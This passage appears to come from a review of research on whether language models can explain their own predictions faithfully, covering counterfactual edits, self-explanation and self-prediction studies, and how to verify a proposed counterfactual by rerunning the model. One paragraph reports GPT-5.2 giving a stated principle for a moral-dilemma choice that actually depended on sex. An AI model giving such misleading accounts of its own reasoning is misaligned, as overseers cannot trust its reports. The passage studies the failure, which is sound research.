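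Measuring each word's importance looks more promising than asking the model which word matters most. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, hid each word of a social media post in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's prediction fell. For Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, hiding the word that caused the largest fall flipped 30.4% of predictions, compared with 13.4% for the word that the model itself named as most important.

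Doi and colleagues then trained the model to name the word they had measured as most influential. This training included no counterfactuals, but the model afterwards wrote valid ones more often on the same kind of posts. Training on counterfactuals built from the measured words raised validity from 30.3% to 59.5% on the posts but lowered it from 24.3% to 19.2% on sentence pairs. The main experiments allowed only one-word edits, so they don't show how well such training would work when a prediction depends on several words.

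### Whether stronger models do better

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues found that model size mattered more than anything else they varied. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of models. The smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement Kalyvas and colleagues measured occurs below that size.

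The two studies also measure different things. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text an edit preserves, not how much larger it is than the smallest edit that would have worked. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether a smaller edit would have worked, since nobody can list every possible review. An edit can also score well on their measure without changing the model's answer. With the words-first request, the smallest LLaMA model kept 83% of the film reviews' text but changed its own answer only 3.5% of the time.

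The difference in tasks probably explains the rest of the gap. Both studies asked for minimal changes, but models with at least 14 billion parameters flipped 74% to 96% of their predictions on text, compared with 10% to 67% on the tables. In a table, a model can change an age by one year and stop just short of the decision boundary. Words rarely allow such small steps. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only one word but may move a short review well past the boundary. A model can therefore succeed on reviews without locating its boundary precisely.

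Large models can usually produce an input that changes their answer, but the tables show that they seldom find the nearest one.

### Evidence from newer models

The LLaMA and Qwen models date from 2024, and o3 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The newer models in use at the end of 2026 may find their boundaries more accurately. Two studies from 2026 tested related abilities in newer models, but neither asked for counterfactuals.

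Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to explain their predictions in words. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar row, which usually differed in one or two features. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors that the predictors made without them. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer removed a slightly smaller share, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models know a little about themselves that an outsider doesn't. Larger models gave better explanations within two families of open models, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Hong and Roth found that explanations had a much smaller benefit for people than for language models.

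Some explanations were badly misleading. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. So its choice depended on sex, which its stated principle left out.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between their predictions and their measured behaviour was only 0.24. It was 0.28 when the same questions were about AI agents in general, and 0.35 when Blandfort and Pawar replaced each model's predictions with the other models' predictions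 about themselves. The newest models were no better at identifying their own particular tendencies.

These results are about rates of behaviour, so they may not carry over to counterfactuals, which are edits to an input. But they resemble what Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw in DeepSeek's reasoning, where the model used general knowledge of house prices instead of predicting its own answer. General knowledge is often enough to choose the right direction for a change, but not to work out how small the change can be.

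### Checking a proposal by running the model

When a language model proposes a counterfactual to its own prediction, the proposal is untested until someone runs the model on it in a fresh conversation. Sampling methods such as Growing Spheres test counterfactuals during the search, because they query the model on every altered row before returning one. Once tested, a self-reported counterfactual is as good evidence as a sampled one, because the model's output on an input doesn't depend on who proposed the input. If the model's answers vary from run to run, a proposal close to the decision boundary may need several runs.

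A counterfactual is minimal only if no input closer to the instance also changes the prediction. One query can't confirm this, although it could reveal a closer input that disproves it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues could check every closer input because none of their tables had more than 1,936 rows. A table with ten features and ten values for each would have ten billion rows. Sampling can show that a closer counterfactual is unlikely, but can't rule one out.

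A short search would still remove much of the excess from a self-reported counterfactual. If o3 changes all four features of a house, there are 14 ways to keep some of the changes and undo the rest, so 14 queries would show whether any of these smaller changes is enough to flip the prediction. Suppose that raising the area from 3,000 to 10,000 square feet is enough by itself. As long as the model never predicts a lower price for a larger house, a binary search would find the smallest sufficient area in four more queries. The result might not be the nearest flip in the table, since a change to other features could be smaller. But it would be valid, and no smaller increase in area alone would work.
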